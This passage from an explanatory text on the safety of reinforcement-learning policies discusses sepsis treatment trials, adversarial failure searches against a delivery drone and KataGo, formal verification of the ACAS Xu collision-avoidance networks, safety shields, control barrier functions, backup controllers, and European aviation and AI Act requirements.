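The trial did not test the AI Clinician, which chooses a dose for each patient and also covers milder sepsis. Earlier vasopressors may help some patients and harm others, and a good policy could in principle distinguish between them. But the result does not support the idea that a general shift from fluids to vasopressors would save many lives, let alone cut deaths from 22% to 8%.

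The 2025 OVISS study applied reinforcement learning to patient records to decide when to add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in sepsis. *ABC’S of AI*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, reports that the study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected a 19% reduction in the odds of death. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. Earlier trials also give the projection little support. *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock* describes both major randomised trials of adding vasopressin as inconclusive.

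The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, compares deaths within 28 days between hospitals following a rule for starting vasopressin early and hospitals following a rule for starting it late. The results could confirm or refute the main lesson that doctors might draw from OVISS, but they won't show whether a policy that chooses the timing for each patient does better than a simple rule. Researchers still publish new policies without trials. For example, in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on one set of records and validated it on another.

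A second set of records can show that a result doesn't depend on one hospital's data, but it can't remove a bias that both sets share, such as the one caused by doctors giving more treatment to sicker patients. Records are therefore a poor substitute for a trial, though they are a reasonable way to choose which policy to test in one.

### Searching for failures on purpose

The drone's engineers have an advantage over doctors, because they can crash a simulated drone as often as they like. They can also use an optimiser to search for failures rather than wait for them to occur by chance. The optimiser chooses the positions of the trees and the timing and strength of the gusts to make the drone's smallest clearance as small as possible. Clearance is a better target than crashes because the optimiser can measure its progress before the first crash. If one gust reduces the clearance from 2 m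 to 0.5 m, the optimiser can try a slightly later or stronger one. The engineers have to limit it to conditions in which the drone is allowed to fly, or it will choose hurricane-force gusts.

Such a search shows that a failure is possible, not how often it will happen. Importance weighting can supply the missing figure, and here it works well because the engineers choose the test conditions themselves. Suppose strong gusts occur on one flight in 1,000. The engineers simulate 10,000 flights, all with strong gusts, and 50 end in a crash. Each simulated flight has a weight of 0.001, so strong gusts contribute

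50/10,000 × 0.001 = 5 crashes per million flights

Random simulation would need about 10 million flights to produce the same 50 crashes. The estimate still depends on how accurate the simulator is and whether strong gusts are that rare. It also leaves out crashes from causes nobody has searched for.

The game of Go shows how much ordinary testing can miss. Go programs became far stronger than any human by playing against copies of themselves. In 2022, researchers used reinforcement learning to train an opponent solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. They kept KataGo's network fixed and rewarded the opponent for winning. The opponent, which human amateurs could beat, won the great majority of its games against KataGo.

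The adversary's most successful method was to lead KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top programs himself. Self-play had done little to correct the weakness, because KataGo's copies shared it and rarely exploited it.

Researchers then tried several defences. They trained KataGo on positions from the attack, alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them, and replaced the usual type of network with a different one. Some worked well against the original attack, but by 2024 researchers had trained new attackers that beat each of the defended programs in most games.

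KataGo's excellent average came from games against opponents that did not look for this weakness. An average depends on how often each situation occurs in the test, so situations that never occur there don't affect it, however badly the policy would handle them. More games of the same kind would have made the average more precise without revealing the fault.

The comparison with a drone is limited because nobody arranges wind and trees to exploit the policy's weaknesses. A failure that requires an exact sequence of gusts may never happen in practice. But some rare situations recur. If the policy misjudges one arrangement of trunks in 10,000, and that arrangement is beside a regular customer's house, the drone could crash there on every delivery. People may also interfere with a drone deliberately, and they can try again after each failed attempt.

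Engineers who find a crash in this way will usually add it to the training and check that the drone now survives. Passing that check is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because some of the Go defences also stopped the attacks they were built for but still lost to new ones. A better test is to run a new search for crashes against the retrained policy, with at least as much computing time as the first.

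## Proving and enforcing limits on the policy's actions

Even a long search that finds no crashes doesn't prove that the policy is safe. For some networks, a computer can prove it. Engineers can also add a component that overrides an unproved network whenever it is about to do something dangerous.

### A lookup table turned into 45 networks

The best-known test case for such proofs is ACAS Xu, a system under development that tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes close. Its designers described the movements of the two aircraft as an MDP and computed the best advice for every combination of sensor readings, rather than training the system by trial and error. They used dynamic programming, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle.

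The resulting table took up over 2 GB, which raised doubts that it would fit on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to imitate it, which together take up less than 3 MB. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five pieces of advice, to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Each combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are at the same height has its own network.

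These networks are easier to check than the delivery drone's policy because anyone can compare their advice with the right answers in the table, and no such table exists for a drone in a forest.

### Checking every possible input

Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if the sum is positive and zero if it isn't. Fixing which neurons are on and which are off reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which standard software can check over a continuous range of inputs. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ on-off combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

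A network with two neurons shows how a program can avoid trying them all. Suppose x is the drone's sideways distance from its course, between −1 and 1 m, and the strength of the steering command is

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

The engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each of the two neurons' outputs lies between 0 and 1, so adding their upper bounds shows only that y is at most 2. The program then splits the problem into two cases. If x is zero or positive, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. These cases cover all of the infinitely many possible inputs, so y never exceeds 1.

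Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a program that delays such splits. It searches for an input that breaks the property, lets some neurons be temporarily inconsistent with their inputs, and repairs them one at a time. It splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. If the search rules out every case, the property holds. These are some of the results for ACAS Xu:

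| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "do nothing" stays below a set limit | Held in 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "do nothing" (two versions) | Held in all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | Held in the one network tested | 5 hours |
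| If the height difference is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Ran out of time |
| If the height difference is large and the last advice was a weak left turn, the advice is to continue it or do nothing | Violated in the one network tested | 11 hours |

The violation revealed an input for which the network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it. Checking the ten properties took about ten days of computing, not counting the checks that ran out of time. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so at worst every known method must work through a huge number of cases. Their program used rounded arithmetic for speed, so, as they acknowledged, it could not strictly guarantee its answers.

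### Whether the aircraft stay apart

All of these properties concern a single decision. A network could advise a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and still cause a collision by reversing the turn five seconds later. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) therefore analyses the whole loop, in which the network advises, the aircraft moves and the network advises again.

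The researchers assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed the system at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. They rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of inputs to check. They then started from every possible near-collision, meaning two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards second by second to find what could have led to it. If a chain of events began with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the system had failed to prevent a near-collision it should have prevented.

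The search usually found such a chain in less than a minute. The same encounters also ended in near-collisions with the original networks, without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into danger.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. They proved that the system with rounded inputs was safe if the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision with the original networks. The proof would apply to a real aircraft only if that aircraft's system also rounded its inputs.

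In random simulations, 1.5 million encounters produced an average of 17 near-collisions when the aircraft were at the same height and 0.07 when their heights were converging. Even 150 million simulations at the same height produced no near-collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 452 feet per second, though the backward search had found one at 882 feet per second.

### What verification can handle in 2026

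Verification programs are now much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three of the 13 programs entered settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The best programs estimate the range of each neuron's output and split the problem when the estimate is too loose, as in the steering example. They did less well on larger networks:

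| Subject of the questions | Settled by the best program |
|---|---|
| Advice from the ACAS Xu networks | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a small neural controller | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates learned by networks, for systems with 2 to 6 state variables | 12 of 12 |
| Recognising objects when a camera moves very slightly | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifiers trained to resist small changes, including deliberately hard cases | 38 of 60 |

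The camera result is limited evidence for the drone because it covered movements of only around a hundredth of a millimetre. At 15 m/s and 50 decisions a second, the drone moves 30 cm between decisions. Engineers could probably prove useful properties of a small network that receives a few distances and speeds, but they probably could not prove that a camera-based policy will recognise every tree.

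Verification programs also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, and the overall winner did so once. The organisers eventually want each program to produce a proof that other software can check.

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that proofs about the whole loop are a separate problem, because the specification concerns the machine's movements as well as the network's output. Researchers compare methods for this in another competition, ARCH-COMP. *Closing the Loop* (2026) introduces CLIPPER, a program that checks the system at fixed time steps. It solved more of the 2025 ARCH-COMP problems than the best earlier method of this type.

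### Building a shield

A shield avoids the need to prove anything about the network, because it checks each action just before the drone carries it out. Its construction has three parts:

1. Engineers model only the movements that matter for safety. For a drone approaching a wall, these are the distance d, the speed v towards the wall and the braking b that the drone can always achieve.
2. They work out the states from which the drone can still stay safe.
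3. At every step, the shield predicts the next state for the policy's chosen action. If that state is outside the safe set, the shield substitutes an action that keeps the drone inside.

Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so the drone can keep its 0.25 m margin as long as

d ≥ 0.25 + v²/(2b)

Suppose b is 9 m/s² and the drone is 6 m from the wall, flying towards it at 10 m/s. The shield looks one step of 0.02 seconds ahead:

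| Action | Next speed | Next distance | Distance needed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 3 m/s² | 10.06 m/s | 5.799 m | 5.872 m | Block |
| Keep the same speed | 10.00 m/s | 5.800 m | 5.806 m | Block |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 9.96 m/s | 5.800 m | 5.761 m | Allow |

The shield blocks the second action, although the shortfall is only 6 mm, because after that step even full braking could not preserve the margin.

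The shield never runs out of permitted actions in this model, which is easy to prove. Full braking for one step of length T reduces both the distance to the wall and the distance needed to stop by vT − ½bT². A drone that starts inside the safe set can therefore always stay inside it. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, call this property forward invariance and use it to define safety.

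Most machines have no such simple formula, so a computer has to find the safe set by elimination. For example, a drone might move 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step and be able to change its speed by one before each move. The program starts with every state in which the drone is at least one square from the wall. It then deletes each state from which every available move leads into the wall or to a deleted state, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the states that remain, a drone at speed 3 is at least four squares from the wall, and one at speed 2 is at least two. If wind can push the drone, the program keeps a state only if some action is safe whatever the gust.

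The computation needed for a shield grows quickly with the number of variables in its model. Six variables with 100 values each give a trillion states, so the model has to leave out most of what the policy observes.

Delay also has to be part of the model. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and the distance reading can be wrong by 0.1 m, a drone at a steady 15 m/s needs

0.25 + 0.1 + 15 × 0.1 + 15²/18 = 14.35 m

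instead of 12.75 m. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, extended shields to cope with late observations and tested them in a driving simulator. For automated parking, he used a shield based on probabilities and a model of how pedestrians move. A shield that assumed the worst of every pedestrian might never let the car leave its space.

### Control barrier functions

The shield above does nothing until the last possible moment and then brakes hard. A control barrier function can make the intervention more gradual. It is a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For every safe state there must be an action u that satisfies

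dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive number that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all. If the condition always holds, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−κt), so it can shrink towards zero but never become negative. More general versions replace κh with another increasing function of h that is zero when h is zero.

For the wall, a suitable function is the distance the drone has to spare:

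h = d − 0.25 − v²/(2b)

If a is the drone's acceleration towards the wall, the condition becomes

a ≤ b(κh/v − 1)

At a distance of 8 m and a speed of 10 m/s, h is 2.19 m. With κ = 1 per second, the drone must brake at 7.0 m/s² or harder. With κ = 5 per second, it may still accelerate at up to 0.9 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the drone must brake fully with either value of κ.

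In operation, a filter changes the policy's action as little as possible while meeting the condition. If the policy outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s², the filter changes it to −7.0 or 0.9 m/s², depending on κ. When the equations of motion have a suitable form, finding the filtered action is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every step.

Barriers can conflict. If two people approach the drone from opposite sides, moving away from one means moving towards the other, and there may be no action that satisfies both conditions. Kushwaha and Biron list this problem among the open questions, along with deadlock, in which the filter keeps the machine safe but stuck.

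For complicated machines, h is hard to find, so some researchers train a network to represent it. They must then check that the condition holds in every state. The 12 learned certificates in the verification competition are such functions, and six of them violated their conditions.

### Switching to a backup controller

Engineers can avoid computing a safe set if they have a simple, trusted backup controller, such as "brake, hover and land". Before each action, a monitor predicts where the drone would be one step later and simulates the backup from there. The policy keeps control unless the simulation shows that the backup could no longer stop the drone safely, in which case the backup takes over immediately, while a safe stop is still possible. The monitor has to simulate only one manoeuvre, which for the drone lasts about two seconds.

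The choice of backup determines how much freedom the policy has. At 15 m/s, braking to a halt takes 12.5 m. Moving 1 m sideways with the same acceleration takes 0.47 seconds, during which the drone covers only 7.1 m. A monitor that can use swerving as a backup could therefore let the drone fly much closer to a tree at full speed, but it would also have to check that the space beside the tree is empty.

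F-16 fighters carry a backup of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up. When that path comes too close to the terrain on a digital map, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin tested it in flight, and the Air Force began using it in 2014. It overrides a human pilot, but the method would work the same way for a neural policy. The designers ranked avoiding the ground third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered with normal flying.

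### What the guarantee depends on

A shield's safety proof holds only for its model of the system. If a damaged rotor leaves the real drone with weaker braking than the shield assumes, the shield will start braking too late, just as a policy trained in a simulator with overly strong brakes would. Engineers can make the shield assume weaker braking, but each such allowance slows the drone on every flight. Kushwaha and Biron describe the need for prior knowledge of the system as a key drawback of shields.

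The shield also depends on the drone's sensors. A laser may miss a thin cable or a pane of glass, and the shield can't keep the drone away from an undetected obstacle. If fog cuts the laser's range to 10 m, the shield has to limit the drone's speed to about 12.3 m/s, allowing for the same delay and measurement error as before.

Engineers also have to think of every hazard. A shield that only guards against walls and trees will let the drone land on a school playing field. The action treated as safe can also cause harm. Hovering avoids a collision, but a drone that hovers above a crowd until its battery runs out will fall on the people below.

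A shield can also be too cautious for the task. Suppose a drone half a metre wide has to pass between two trees. If the shield requires a margin of 0.25 m on each side, plus 0.1 m per side for sensor error and 0.2 m per side for gusts, the gap must be at least 1.6 m. If the only route to a customer has a gap of 1.4 m, the shield will stop the drone every time, and if the policy keeps commanding forward motion, the drone will hover until its battery runs low. It would be better to detect this after a few seconds and send the drone home.

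Engineers should record how often the shield intervenes. If it intervenes on every flight, the policy probably hasn't learned to avoid obstacles, and safety depends entirely on the shield's model. Rare interventions are more reassuring, but engineers should still investigate each one, because it may reveal a situation that the policy handles badly.

### What European regulators ask for

Aviation authorities normally expect engineers to trace each safety requirement to the code that meets it, but engineers can't do this with a neural network's weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed an alternative called learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*. Developers define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data cover those conditions, and test the trained model on unseen data. They test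 it again after installing it on its final hardware. EASA also expects explanations suited to the system's users and measures against any remaining risk.

This guidance doesn't fit the delivery drone well. It covers systems that assist a person or work in a team with one, while a drone that makes its own decisions would belong to a higher level of automation. EASA also wrote it for supervised and unsupervised learning and left reinforcement learning for later. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications. It also examined mathematical proof in a 2023 report with Collins Aerospace, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*.

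The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, puts stricter duties on providers of systems it classes as high-risk. They must manage risks, keep technical documentation, log events automatically, and achieve suitable levels of accuracy and robustness. They must also give users enough information to interpret a system's output and understand its limits, and must design the system so that people can monitor, override and stop it.

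These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. The Act leaves drones to aviation law, but requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules. For now, the duties are therefore only a guide to what the drone's engineers may have to show.

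### Which demands the drone can meet

| Demand | Evidence the engineers could offer | Can a trained policy meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | Limits on wind, light and obstacles, with tests up to each limit | Yes |
| Training data that cover those conditions | Records of the simulated conditions, and comparisons between simulated and real flights | Partly |
| Accuracy and robustness | Crash counts from flights in new places, searches for failures, and proofs for small networks | Partly |
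| Limits on dangerous actions | A proof of the shield within its model, and measurements of braking, delay and sensor error | Yes, for the listed hazards |
| Records of operation | Logs of sensor readings, actions and shield interventions | Yes |
| Output that users can interpret | Known failure conditions, and the shield's reason for each intervention | Partly |
| Human oversight | Tested controls for cancelling a flight or landing early | Yes, for slow decisions |

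The demand for suitable data is hard to apply to reinforcement learning. A supervised classifier learns from a fixed dataset that an inspector can examine, but the drone's policy generated its own training data by flying, and the data changed as the policy improved. An inspector would also have to examine the simulator and the reward function, and a good match between simulated and real flights in calm weather is little evidence of how well they match in gusts.

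The engineers can explain the shield's decisions but usually not the policy's, so they can make the system only partly transparent. If the law is meant to let operators use the system properly, a clear list of conditions in which the drone fails may be more useful than an explanation of each turn.

Human oversight is easy to provide, but it is too slow to prevent some accidents. A drone flying at 15 m/s travels 30 m in the two seconds an operator might take to notice a problem and press a button. The operator can cancel a delivery because a crowd has gathered at the landing site, but can't prevent a collision with a tree. That requires an automatic shield, which engineers can write as a short conventional program and certify by the established methods for aircraft software.
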